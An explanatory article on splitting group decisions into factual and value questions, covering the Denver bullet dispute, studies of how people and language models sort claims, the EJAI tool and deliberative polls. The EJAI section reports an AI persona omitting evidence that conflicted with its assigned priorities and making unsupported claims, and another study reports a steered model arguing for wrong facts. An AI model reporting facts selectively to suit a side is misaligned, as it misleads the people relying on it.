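# Splitting factual questions from value questions when AI helps groups decide

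## What does it mean to split a group decision into facts and values?

Splitting a group decision into facts and values means settling what is true separately from what the group wants, and combining the two answers only at the end. The idea comes from philosophy and the psychology of judgment, and people argued about it long before computers. It has become a practical matter for AI because groups now use AI systems to collect opinions, check claims and draft compromises. Designers of these systems must choose, if only by default, whether users argue about facts and aims in one conversation or two.

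### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a village council has to decide whether to build a flood barrier. A resident who says the river flooded the high street twice in the past ten years is making a factual claim, which is a claim about how the world is, was or will be that evidence could in principle show to be true or false. "The barrier would cut the yearly chance of a flood to one in fifty" is also a factual claim, although nobody at the meeting can check it that evening. A resident who says an open view of the river is worth more than dry cellars is making a value claim, which is a claim about what is good, fair or worth more than something else. "We should build it" is an action choice, the decision about what to do, and it depends on both kinds of claim.

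"The riverbank is unsafe" is harder to place because it is a mixed claim, one that both describes and evaluates. The speaker reports some chance of harm and judges that chance to be more than people should have to live with. Two residents can agree about every flood on record and still disagree about whether the riverbank is "unsafe". Political argument is full of such words ("exorbitant" rents, a "failing" school), and separating the facts from the value judgment in them takes work. Somebody has to ask how likely each harm is and then, separately, how much of it is too much. Both people and AI systems sometimes sort claims wrongly.

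Kenneth Hammond, an American psychologist who spent part of his career on policy disputes, categorized disputes a little differently. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that Hammond and a co-author held that people fight over the facts, the future, values and action, as well as over who gets what. In the terms used here, disputes about the future are factual, but they are harder to settle because the evidence has not come in yet.

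The split goes back philosophically to a remark by David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume saw that it was far from obvious how anyone gets from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Philosophers usually state the principle as "no 'ought' follows from an 'is' alone". For example, "the barrier would prevent most floods" does not imply that the village should build it. The argument also needs a value claim, such as "preventing floods is worth the money and the lost view". Some philosophers reject the principle, among them ethical naturalists, who identify moral properties with natural ones. In practice, though, a council can hardly avoid needing a value judgment as well as hydrology to reach a decision.

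Hume's point is about logic. It does not show that different people should settle the two kinds of premise, or that the same people should settle them at different times. Those claims are about how to organise a group, and they need separate arguments.

### The formula behind the split

Decision theory turns the two premises into arithmetic. For an option *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

$$\text{Worth}(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a) \times V(o)$$

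Here *P(o | a)* is the probability that outcome *o* happens if the group picks option *a*, and *V(o)* is how good or bad that outcome would be. For each option, the group multiplies the probability of every outcome by its value and adds up the products, then picks the option with the highest total. *P(o | a)* is the factual part of the decision, and *V(o)* is the value part.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is useful. The barrier takes away 3 points, through taxes and the lost view, whether or not the river rises, and it lowers the chance of a flood to 2%. A supporter thinks the chance without a barrier is 10% and values a flood at −50 points. For her, doing nothing is worth 0.10 × (−50) = −5 and building is worth −3 + 0.02 × (−50) = −4, so she votes to build. Two of her neighbours vote against it.

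| Resident | Chance of flood, no barrier | Value of a flood | Worth of doing nothing | Worth of building | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 10% | −50 | −5.0 | −4.0 | Build |
| Neighbour who doubts the forecast | 5% | −50 | −2.5 | −4.0 | Don't build |
| Neighbour who minds floods less | 10% | −30 | −3.0 | −3.6 | Don't build |

A show of hands doesn't reveal the difference between the two neighbours. A hydrologist with better data might change the mind of the one who doubts the forecast, but that data is irrelevant to the one who minds floods less.

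The formula assumes that everything anyone cares about is a feature of some outcome and can be measured on one scale. If a resident thinks the council has no right to take the land, whatever the river does, the formula can't account for that objection unless somebody includes "the council took the land" in the description of the outcomes.

### The Denver bullet dispute

The best-known early trial of the split concerned police ammunition in Denver, Colorado. Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman published it in 1976 as *Science, Values, and Human Judgment*. Dawes retells it in some detail in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979).

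In 1974 the Denver Police Department decided to change its handgun bullets. The police complained that the conventional round-nosed bullet had too little "stopping effectiveness", the ability to incapacitate a person so that he or she cannot fire back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. Its supporters said that it flattened on impact, and so penetrated less, stopped people better and was less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-points were simply outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far more injury. The dispute led to a draft law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974). The city held public hearings, and both sides sought support from ballistics experts. Hammond and Adelman write that people held to their original opinions "with enthusiasm and tenacity".

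Hammond and Adelman thought the trouble was that everyone argued for or against a particular bullet. Saying "we should have the hollow-point" states a choice of action but hides both what the speaker thinks the bullet does and what the speaker thinks a police bullet is for. As a result, the policymakers were acting as unqualified ballistics experts, and the ballistics experts as poor policymakers.

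So the two researchers took the question apart. They went to the policymakers first and asked, in effect, what mattered about a bullet, leaving aside which bullet was best. Three dimensions came out of this:

- stopping effectiveness, which they defined as the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire
- the probability of serious injury
- the probability of harm to bystanders

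The ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each dimension. They estimated what each bullet would do and were no longer asked which one Denver should buy.

The ratings showed that serious injury and harm to bystanders went together almost perfectly, since both depend heavily on how far a bullet penetrates. Stopping effectiveness was less closely related to them because it depends heavily on the width of the entry wound. A bullet that makes a wide, shallow wound can therefore do well on all three counts. People at the hearings had argued as though the city could make its officers safer only by accepting more injury to everyone else.

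The Denver policymakers still had to set the weights, that is, decide how much each dimension should count. Hammond's school had a technique for finding the weights a person uses. A researcher shows the person a series of cases described on several dimensions, collects an overall judgment of each, and fits a regression equation to the answers; the coefficients are the weights. Hammond and a colleague had built an interactive computer program, POLICY, that let people see their own weights, compare them with an opponent's and try out changes. The policymakers in Denver could not agree on the weights, and Hammond and Adelman suggested counting the three dimensions equally. The values in the final sum therefore came from a compromise the researchers proposed, not from a public vote or any official's considered priorities.

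Written out, the calculation for each bullet *b* comes to

$$\text{Score}(b) = w_S\,S(b) - w_I\,I(b) - w_B\,B(b)$$

where *S*, *I* and *B* are the experts' ratings for stopping effectiveness, serious injury and harm to bystanders, and the three weights *w* are equal. This is the general formula again. The ratings stand in for probabilities and the weights for the values of the three events. It needs one assumption, that the values simply add, so that an injured bystander counts as equally bad whether or not the suspect stopped shooting.

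The winning bullet had more stopping effectiveness than the standard round-nosed bullet and was less likely to injure the person hit or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point the department had first recommended. The City Council and the other parties accepted it, and the Denver police were using it by the time Hammond and Adelman published their account.

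A footnote in Dawes helps show how much of this result came from the facts and how much from the weights. Only eight bullets lay on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other bullet did better on either stopping effectiveness or probability of harm without doing worse on the other. Any weighting rule would have picked one of these eight. To rule out the rest, the policymakers needed only the experts' ratings and the basic agreement that stopping an attacker is good and harming people is bad. The winner also beat the old bullet on all three dimensions, so nobody who cared about any of them had a reason to keep the old one. This probably explains the easy acceptance better than any merit of equal weights does.

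Among the eight, however, the weights did matter. Dawes reports that scores of this type often change little when the weights change. For example, if X and Y are unrelated, a score that counts X twice and Y once still correlates at 0.80 with a score that counts Y twice and X once. But he adds that this seems to hold only when the variables do not conflict, and on a Pareto frontier they always do. A bullet on the frontier that stops people better also does more harm, so somebody has to decide how much harm the extra stopping is worth.

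Equal weights were not quite neutral. They have no meaning until someone has put the ratings on a common scale, and choosing the scale is another way of setting the weights. Injury and bystander harm also rose and fell together, so equal weights on a common scale gave about two thirds of the total to the property behind both of them and one third to stopping effectiveness. That may have been right, since a wounded suspect and a wounded bystander are separate harms, but it was still a value judgment, made through the list of dimensions before anyone had discussed weights. The list also gave zero weight to any concern it left out. The ratings covered the objection to "dum-dum" bullets if it was about injury, but not if it was about a police force using a kind of bullet that critics regarded as outlawed.

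The Denver case is encouraging but weak evidence for splitting decisions in general. It is a single dispute, and the council's acceptance doesn't show what happened on the street afterwards. The available bullets also happened to include one that was better than the old bullet in every respect at issue, and many disputes have no such option.

### Whether to split

Adelman later turned the Denver study and others like it into a general procedure, which Dhami and Mumpower summarise. Policymakers should judge what ought to be, and technical experts should judge what is or will be. Analysts can model both kinds of judgment and combine them by explicit calculation, and should then show the participants what their judgments imply. Each kind of question therefore has its own adjudicator, meaning whoever has the final say.

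One reason to split a decision this way is that it makes a stuck dispute easier to work on. Denver can commission a study of how far a hollow-point bullet penetrates, but not of whether the bullet is right for the city. The split also keeps experts from deciding a community's aims in the name of expertise, and keeps everyone else from presenting their preferences as science. The policy scholar Roger Pielke has criticized this second practice at length. According to *In defense of facts*, a post on the EDR blog from the University of Utah's law school, he thinks people in politics tend to avoid open debate about values and mask their preferences with scientific facts, although science alone cannot resolve most of the problems at issue. Finally, the split shows a group where it disagrees. The neighbours who voted against the flood barrier need different conversations, and they won't have them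 while each knows only that the other voted no.

Disagreements can be harder to locate than this suggests, because some are about neither facts nor values. Dhami and Mumpower describe a series of experiments in which researchers chose or trained pairs of people to weigh the same clues differently, then had them make predictions together. In each round, both people judged alone, talked until they had a joint answer, privately revised their judgments, and then saw the correct answer. Over many rounds, their rules for weighing the clues became similar. They kept disagreeing because they had also become less consistent in applying those rules, and this inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict than the remaining differences between the rules did. People with different priorities can also reach the same verdict, because the options that serve one priority also tend to serve the other. In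 Denver, someone who cared only about suspects and someone who cared only about bystanders would have ranked the bullets almost identically. The experimental tasks had correct answers, so extending their results to disagreements about values is a guess. Still, a group that compares only its final verdicts can be wrong about whether its members agree.

The first objection to splitting is that the line between facts and values is unclear. *The blurred line between facts and values*, from the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), argues that even "I had my lunch at midday" relies on conventions about how to measure time and what counts as lunch, and that values such as social coordination lie behind those conventions. *A framework for scientific advice on health*, a 2013 European guide for bodies that advise governments, concludes from studies of such advice that nobody can draw a sharp boundary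 between facts and values. *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, a 2014 commentary, agrees, partly because values affect how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. If the line is unclear, whoever draws it gains power. In Denver, the ballistics experts were given the "serious injury" column, but "serious" mixes fact and value, so giving them that column let them decide how bad an injury had to be to count as serious. Someone who gets a contested question classed as technical takes it away from voters without winning an argument about it. People can also do the reverse and dismiss an inconvenient finding as a matter of opinion.

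Some of the confusion between facts and values is tactical. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, observes that an adversary may benefit from phrasing factual hypotheses so that they are hard to evaluate. He imagines an opponent of apple juice who argues that it does harm at five gallons per person per year. Showing that something has no effect is intrinsically difficult, so the juice's defenders can never fully rebut the claim. The claim is still factual, but in a case like this the group needs a rule about who has to produce the evidence, and choosing that rule is partly a matter of values.

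Much of the case against splitting facts from values applies more to assigning them to separate groups of people than to recording them separately. A group can write its probabilities in one column and its weights in another, and let anyone challenge an entry or the column it sits in, without permanently giving either column to one profession. *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* recommends something close to this. It asks scientists to be as open as they can about how interests and values may influence their reasoning, while still striving for objectivity, and it cites a US National Research Council report that called for broad deliberation about the values that inform risk assessments. Adelman's recipe assigns the columns to different people, so it depends more on someone's ability to draw the line well. Even carefully recorded judgments may not combine, because a group that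 votes on the parts of a question separately can end up with answers that contradict each other.

### Where current tools stand

Methods for helping groups decide differ in how far they separate questions of fact from questions of value. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they study balanced material, discuss it and question experts. It separates the two in part, because the experts answer questions of fact and the citizens make the choice, but the citizens discuss everything together. Polis, an online tool where participants vote on short statements written by other participants, does not separate them, so a forecast can appear next to a moral principle in the same list. AI mediators, which are AI systems that collect, summarise, check or combine the views of a group that has to decide, also mostly leave facts and values mixed. Community Notes, in which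 volunteers on the social network X write and rate notes on misleading posts, deals mainly with facts. It selects notes by bridging, which means ranking them by their support among people who usually disagree instead of by total support. Futarchy, a form of government proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, makes the sharpest separation of the five. Voters choose a goal measure, the number by which they will later judge a policy's success. Traders then bet on which policy would raise it, in conditional markets that refund every bet if the government does not adopt the policy in question.

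## Can people and AI systems tell factual claims from value claims?

People and AI systems both tell factual claims from value claims better than chance, but both often fail on claims that mix the two. Tools that split a decision into factual and value questions depend on this skill, because a person or an AI system has to sort what people say before the group can settle the facts or weigh the values.

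### From a comment to sorted claims

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes rules for lenders and debt collectors, took public comments online about a proposed debt-collection rule. One commenter objected to collectors who phone people at work. *Argument Mining with Structured SVMs and RNNs* (Niculae, Park and Cardie, 2017) reprints part of the comment. Using the comment in a decision that separates factual questions from value questions takes four steps.

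1. Cut the comment into single claims. "No calls to employers should be allowed, as this jeopardizes the debtor's job" contains two: a demand for a ban, and a statement about what the calls do to people's jobs.
2. Label each claim. The demand is an action choice and the statement about jobs is a factual claim.
3. Link the claims that support one another. The statement about jobs is the commenter's reason for the ban. The commenter also mentions that most companies have rules about personal calls, and this supports two further points: that colleagues may report the calls to a supervisor, and that collectors should hang up once they learn the debtor is at work.
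4. Route each claim to an adjudicator. Someone with employment data can check how often such calls cost people their jobs, and the Bureau decides on the ban.

Computer scientists call the first three steps argument mining. Mistakes in early steps carry over into later ones. For example, if the software doesn't split the sentence about employers, it will probably label the whole sentence a demand, and nobody will check the part about jobs.

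### How well people sort

The best-known test with human participants is Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018). Pew, a US polling organisation, showed 5,035 American adults five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline statements. It asked them to classify each statement as factual "whether you think it is accurate or not" or as an opinion "whether you agree with it or not", so that they would not sort the statements by whether they believed them.

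In Pew Research Center's detailed results, 26% of respondents recognised all five factual statements and 35% recognised all five opinions. Pew considers the overall result only a little better than guessing. For example, 72% got at least three of the factual statements right, and someone guessing would do that half the time. But someone guessing would get all five right only about 3% of the time, so a fair number of people can do the task.

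Party loyalty affected the answers. Among Democrats, 89% recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement, against 63% of Republicans. But 37% of Democrats labelled as factual the opinion that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the health of the economy, against 17% of Republicans. People who mistook a factual statement for an opinion mostly disagreed with it.

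In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler and Mondak (2024) tried to measure how much of the error is partisan. They used a 2019 survey in which 2,500 Americans sorted ten of Pew's statements and two new ones into facts and opinions. Six statements suited Democrats and six suited Republicans, and each set held three facts and three opinions. Someone who called every statement that suited their own party a fact, and the rest opinions, would therefore get exactly six right, which is also the average score from random guessing. Mettler and Mondak could tell partisan respondents from guessers by counting how many answers favoured the respondent's own party.

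They scored accuracy as improvement over chance, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by twelve. Nine right answers out of twelve score 50%, and six or fewer score zero. Partisan error uses the same scale, from zero when six or fewer answers favour the respondent's own party to 100% when all twelve do. The rest is other error. The averages were 26.9% accuracy, 28.5% partisan error and 44.6% other error, and 45.7% of respondents did no better than chance. Guessing alone would produce about 11% accuracy and 11% partisan error, so not all of the "partisan" error comes from partisanship. Still, people with more education and political knowledge made fewer other errors but hardly fewer partisan ones, and partisan error rose with how much people preferred their own party's politicians to the other side's.

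The hardest item was "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old". This is a factual claim, though a false one, and only 26% of respondents called it factual. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many respondents thought something like "people who say that are wrong, but they're entitled to their opinion". A tool that sends only factual claims to a fact-checker would let through false claims that people had labeled as opinions out of politeness.

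Some of the gap between parties may come from insincere answers. Graham and Yair (2025), in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, suspected that people use the fact-or-opinion question to show what they think of a statement when they have no other way to say so. In four survey experiments in the United States and Israel, with 10,614 respondents, they first asked some people whether they agreed with each statement or thought it accurate. This narrowed the gaps between political camps. They estimate that insincere answers had inflated the gaps by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. Accuracy did not improve, however. Some people stopped giving answers they knew were wrong, but others stopped giving right answers that they had given only to make a point. A group tool could easily ask "do you agree?" before "what kind of claim is this?", but this would probably make people's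 sorting less partisan without making it more accurate.

The tests also explain part of the failure. Pew classifies the minimum-wage statement as an opinion, but what a $15 minimum would do to jobs and prices is a factual question. Only "essential" and "health" call for a judgment, so a respondent who called the statement factual was half right. Mettler and Mondak concede a similar point about "ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory", which both surveys count as factual although people can disagree about what is significant. Respondents had only two options and could not answer "both".

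### How well machines sort

Argument mining gives software more categories for sorting claims. Park and Cardie (2018), in *A Corpus of eRulemaking User Comments for Measuring Evaluability of Arguments*, had people label 731 of the comments on the debt-collection rule using five categories.

| Label | What it covers | Example from the comments | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACT | Claims that public evidence can check | "banks can simply add this provision to their Loan Sale Agreements" | 785 |
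| TESTIMONY | The writer's own experience | "We receive repeated calls trying to get contact information" | 1,117 |
| VALUE | Judgments that do not call for a specific action | "the double penalty against the consumer is certainly unfair" | 2,182 |
| POLICY | Proposals for action | "there ought to be sanctions" | 815 |
| REFERENCE | Sources | A link or citation | 32 |

The labels suit a decision that is split into factual and value questions, except in how they handle forecasts. Park and Cardie count a claim as FACT only if evidence for it could exist when the commenter writes, which excludes forecasts. Pew made a similar choice when it classed a prediction about terrorism as borderline, and 74% of its respondents called that prediction an opinion. But a group deciding what to do depends heavily on forecasts, such as how many floods a barrier would prevent. A tool for these groups needs a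 separate label for forecasts, or its users will treat them as matters of taste.

Two annotators labelled each comment independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. Agreement between the first two was 64.8% on type and 44.1% on links, where 0% is the level expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. They often disagreed about whether a claim was FACT or VALUE when it contained both, as in "Unfortunate, but yes they are allowed to deny due process". They then had to guess whether the writer mainly wanted to express a feeling or state a fact. Park and Cardie note that splitting the text into smaller pieces would solve this but would make the splitting harder to automate.

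The early software did worst on factual claims, the category that a fact-checker needs. Niculae and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which is high only if a program finds most claims of a type and is usually right when it assigns that label (100 is perfect). Their best program scored 76 on VALUE and 77 on POLICY but only 42 on FACT, and the most common mistake across their programs was to label a FACT as a VALUE. The best program's average across all types was about 73, but a single claim raised it. The test set contained only one REFERENCE, which the program labeled correctly, and that claim counted as much in the average as all 491 VALUE claims together. Without it, the average is about 67.

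Language models have since beaten these scores. In *Argument Mining with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq (2025) trained eight open-weight models on the same comments. The best, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, averaged 87.3 on the labels and 72.3 at deciding which claims support each other. The second score is less impressive than it looks, because only about 3% of the possible pairs are linked, and a model that calls most pairs unrelated is nearly always right about them. If the 72.3 gives equal weight to linked and unlinked pairs, as such averages usually do, the score on linked pairs alone was probably below 50. People had already divided the comments into claims, so the experiment did not test whether the models could do that first step.

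Most tests of newer models use related tasks. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) covers models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but does not use fact and value labels. In that study, one open-weight model's accuracy on arguments about abortion ranged from 71% to 79% depending on the prompt. Guida et al. (2025) tested four language models on more than 2,000 opinion comments and found strong results overall, but systematic weaknesses on the long, nuanced or emotional comments that people tend to write about things they care about.

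Researchers already use language models to separate factual claims from value claims. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) has a model label each online post as a proposition of fact, value or policy, with only one label allowed even if the post mixes them. Other uses of models don't make this distinction. For example, *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of models that sort public comments on a proposed rule, prompts them to identify the commenter's position and main argument but not what kind of claim the argument is.

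The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than most of the models in these studies and probably make fewer mistakes. But better models can't remove people's disagreement about which label is right. In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), annotators read comments by Dutch residents about local energy policy and agreed well on each comment's topic but much less on the values behind it. Singh (2026), in *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, had two people mark the values, conflicts between values and points of agreement in six invented discussions about public safety. Both people marked the same 28 items, but another 56 were each marked by only one person, so no model could have matched both.

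A model that labels claims correctly might still mix facts and values in its own reasoning. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose 175 value statements, then identified the direction along which its internal activity varied most. Positions along this direction predicted the model's verdicts (a correlation of 0.89). They also almost perfectly matched positions along a direction derived separately from true and false statements about the order of the alphabet. When the researchers pushed the model's activity along the shared direction, it gave wrong answers to factual questions and wrote coherent arguments for them. On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed either how the animals differ or how they are related, depending on which way the researchers pushed. They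 found a similar direction in all eight models they examined.

Some of this overlap may arise only because both tasks require a yes-or-no answer. The model also showed the bias when artificially pushed, not in ordinary use. The finding still gives reason to check whether a model reports facts differently when it has also taken a side.

### Can anyone take a mixed claim apart?

The claims that divided Park and Cardie's annotators raise an old philosophical question about words that both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call such words, including "cruel", "generous" and "selfish", thick. They call words such as "good" and "wrong" thin, because these do little besides evaluate. "Unsafe" in the riverbank example is also thick. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Väyrynen, 2016) surveys the debate about how description and evaluation combine in thick words, and whether the evaluation is part of the word's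 meaning at all.

Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick word can't be separated. He rejected the view that "cruel" means something purely descriptive, such as "causing deep suffering", plus disapproval. Putnam pointed out that surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain without being cruel, and that someone who lures a gifted young person into debauchery to stop them from using their talent is cruel even if the victim never feels any pain. Attempts to repair the description tend to bring in another thick word, such as "callous". Putnam concluded that a speaker has to understand the evaluative point of view behind "cruel" to know which acts count as cruel. Yet the word still describes, since historians can check a claim that a king's cruelty provoked rebellions. John McDowell had earlier made a related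 case, known as the disentangling argument (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016).

Defenders of the split reply that the lack of a value-free synonym for a thick word proves little. Nobody can define "game" exactly either, and that isn't because the word hides a value judgment. They add that an outsider can learn which acts a community calls blasphemous without sharing its disapproval. Nor is it clear how a thick word could be wholly evaluative. One proposal is that cruelty is a way of being bad, as red is a way of being coloured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the objection that nothing can be red and yellow all over, but an act can be both selfish and brutal. It also notes that many writers think a thick word can be praise in one setting and criticism in another. If so, the word's descriptive meaning must be at least partly independent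 of its evaluation.

A group can make a decision without settling most of this. It only needs an account of what one speaker means by "cruel" in one dispute, not a definition that works for every case. But Putnam's examples suggest that any such account will lose some of the word's meaning. Suppose a commenter writes, "It is cruel to phone debtors at work." Here are two reasonable ways to split the sentence.

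| | Split by harm | Split by motive |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | Calls at work distress debtors and cost some of them their jobs. | Collectors phone debtors at work because embarrassment makes people pay. |
| Value claim | That harm is too high a price for the money recovered. | Nobody should use embarrassment to collect a debt. |
| What it leaves out | Why the collectors call | How much harm the calls do |

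The harm version concerns only the effects of a call, so ringing the debtor's office by mistake counts the same as doing it to shame the debtor. Under the motive version, only the collector's intent matters, whether nobody overheard the call or it got the debtor fired. Checking the harm version calls for evidence such as a survey of debtors, while checking the motive version calls for evidence such as the collectors' training manuals. The two versions also point to different rules. A limit of one call a week might satisfy someone who meant the harm version, but it would still allow collectors to call in order to shame debtors. Software that picks one version without telling the commenter has therefore made part of the decision. A safer design would show the commenter the proposed split, let them correct it, and keep the original sentence beside it.

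### A tool that gives two sides the same evidence

EJAI, an experimental system for residents who face a proposed data center, separates evidence from interpretation (Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues, *EJAI*, 2026). The user picks a county on a map and asks a question, and the system retrieves relevant documents, local statistics and public testimony. It answers with citations and states what data are missing. The user can then call on two AI personas, an "Environmental Advocate" that prioritizes public health and local voices and a "Corporate Executive" that prioritizes investment and timely development. Both receive the same evidence, with instructions to keep their factual claims consistent with it and to challenge each other without seeking consensus. A table called the deliberation matrix then lists the core issue, the shared evidence, each persona's interpretation and the missing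 information.

The personas have different assigned priorities but the same evidence, so their disagreements should mostly reflect values. However, the matrix has no separate entry for values, so users have to infer what each side cares about from the interpretations.

The researchers first tested the system on 21 questions, without users. It made 128 factual claims when it answered without personas. The retrieved evidence supported 126 of them according to one AI judge, GPT-4o, and 116 according to a stricter one, GPT-6 Astra. When the researchers withheld evidence, the system acknowledged the gap in 32 of 33 cases.

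The personas were less reliable. By GPT-4o's count, the Environmental Advocate covered all 27 parts of the questions it received, but the Corporate Executive covered only 23 because it left out evidence that conflicted with its priorities. The Executive also made 14 of the 20 unsupported claims in the persona tests, including that data centers use "recycled water for cooling". Assigning values to the model changed which facts it reported, without anyone tampering with its internal activity. When the two personas answered in turn, they together covered 26 or 27 of the 27 parts, which restored most of the missing evidence. The personas ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model by late 2026, and a stronger one might leave out less.

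Fifteen people then prepared for an imaginary town hall meeting about a data center. Each spent eight minutes with a map and documents, eight with the same material plus an ordinary chatbot, and eight with EJAI. The researchers recorded people checking claims 21 times with EJAI, 12 times with the chatbot and 5 times with only the map and documents. Discussion of trade-offs, which the personas might have encouraged, did not increase. The researchers counted 8 instances with EJAI and 11 in each of the other conditions. People also drew less on local testimony when they used EJAI. These counts are only suggestive because there were so few participants, and the study can't show which of EJAI's features made the difference because it added several at once.

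Some participants liked rehearsing an argument with the personas, but one complained that the personas had "their conclusions before their information". Participants were less critical of the map's statistics. One said the statistics felt "official", and another took them "at face value", although someone had chosen which ones to show and averaged them over whole counties.

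## What do deliberative polls show about separating expert facts from citizens' choices?

Deliberative polls show that ordinary citizens can learn from experts and then make their own choice, but not that experts can supply the facts without influencing that choice, because somebody has to decide which options and harms the citizens read about. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, proposed the method in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling?*, more than 150 polls have been held in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

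### Who controls each step

1. A polling firm recruits a random sample of the public, which determines whose values will count. The sample also depends on who is willing. For a 2023 poll about AI chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, the firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its volunteer panels. About 5,500 were interested and 1,545 took part, according to Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*.
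2. The sample answers a first survey. The organisers write the policy proposals, and the citizens rate how strongly they support each one.
3. The organisers send out a briefing with background facts and arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory group checks it for accuracy and balance. Ideally its members have opposed interests, so that an omission that suits one member will annoy another. Organisers and experts control the facts at this step.
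4. The citizens discuss the proposals in small groups. A moderator keeps order but doesn't rule on what is true, so facts and values mix freely.
5. Each group agrees on questions, and competing experts answer them in front of everyone. The citizens choose what to ask, while the organisers choose who answers.
6. The citizens answer the original questions again, in private. They make the choice, although the result is only advice unless some authority has promised to follow it.

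Citizens in a deliberative poll have the final say even on the facts. Before a 2021 poll on climate policy, the organisers told participants that each person would "decide what to believe for themselves". In Denver, by contrast, the ballistics experts' ratings went straight into a formula. Poll participants privately combine the experts' facts with their own values, and the final survey mostly records the resulting choices. A citizen who turns against a proposal may have changed their mind about what it would do or about what matters.

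### What participants learn

In November 2025, Meta, which sells AI glasses, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll of 319 Americans on what such glasses should record and who should make the rules (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Software moderated the video discussions by managing the speaking queue, nudging quiet people to talk, stepping in when someone was uncivil and helping each group write its questions for the experts. Participants could also consult a chatbot that answered only from the briefing, and 56.5% did. More than 90% agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part, but 20% thought it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

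| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knew what "frontier AI" means | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| Knew what an AI "hallucination" is | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| Knew what kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |
| Opposed glasses that decide for themselves when to record | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Wanted glasses to record only on the wearer's command | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| Wanted no rules on using the glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |

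Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves rose by 18 points, but support for them fell by only about 2. The rest of the increase came from people in the middle of the scale and people who had given no opinion. On this question, the poll seems to have helped undecided people form a view more than it changed anyone's mind.

Participants learned the vocabulary better than they learned how AI works. Their opinions changed on privacy and control, which the five quiz questions barely covered, so the quiz scores can't explain much of that change. A control group that did not deliberate also answered both surveys, but the published comparison covers only its answers before the event, so it doesn't show whether the control group's opinions changed too.

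The 2023 chatbot poll had a stronger design because the researchers could compare participants' changes with those of a 1,108-person control group. Correct answers about hallucinations rose from 39.5% to 60.0% among German participants and from 34.0% to 49.6% among Americans. Brazilians gained only 7.4 points on that question and did slightly worse on how chatbots work. Every answer was in the briefing, so the quiz measured how much of it people had absorbed.

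Even in this comparison, the people who deliberated may have been unusual. The organisers drew both groups from people who had expressed interest, but only 39% of those invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the controls finished. In Germany, participants and controls already differed slightly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event.

In the 2023 poll, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% before deliberation to 54.4% after. The same measure rose in all ten national samples the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025. These figures can't show whether people learned about real benefits or whether the material at the events, which an AI company sponsored, favoured AI.

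### Does learning change people's minds?

The organisers of deliberative polls tend to think that learning facts changes participants' opinions. In a Q&A about the 2021 climate poll on the Stanford Woods Institute website, they attributed the swings in opinion to participants learning more about climate change. As evidence, they cited a rise, especially among Republicans, in the belief that human action is causing climate change. But people can learn and change their minds on the same weekend without one causing the other.

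Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) found support for the organisers' view in *Considered Opinions*, a study of a 1994 poll on crime that brought about 300 people to Manchester, England. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. Across the poll's questions, changes of opinion correlated with knowledge, but learning may not have caused them, since attentive people might both learn more and reconsider more for other reasons. In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, however, David Sanders (2012) tested five possible explanations for the changes of opinion among about 350 Europeans at a 2009 poll, and none of them, including learning, explained much.

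In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) measured the opinions of a twelve-person citizens' jury partway through its work on the future of a road through an Australian rainforest. The jurors changed their views more while gathering information than during the formal discussion afterwards. That suggests information matters more than discussion, but twelve people is a very small sample, and the information stage came first, when opinions had the most room to change.

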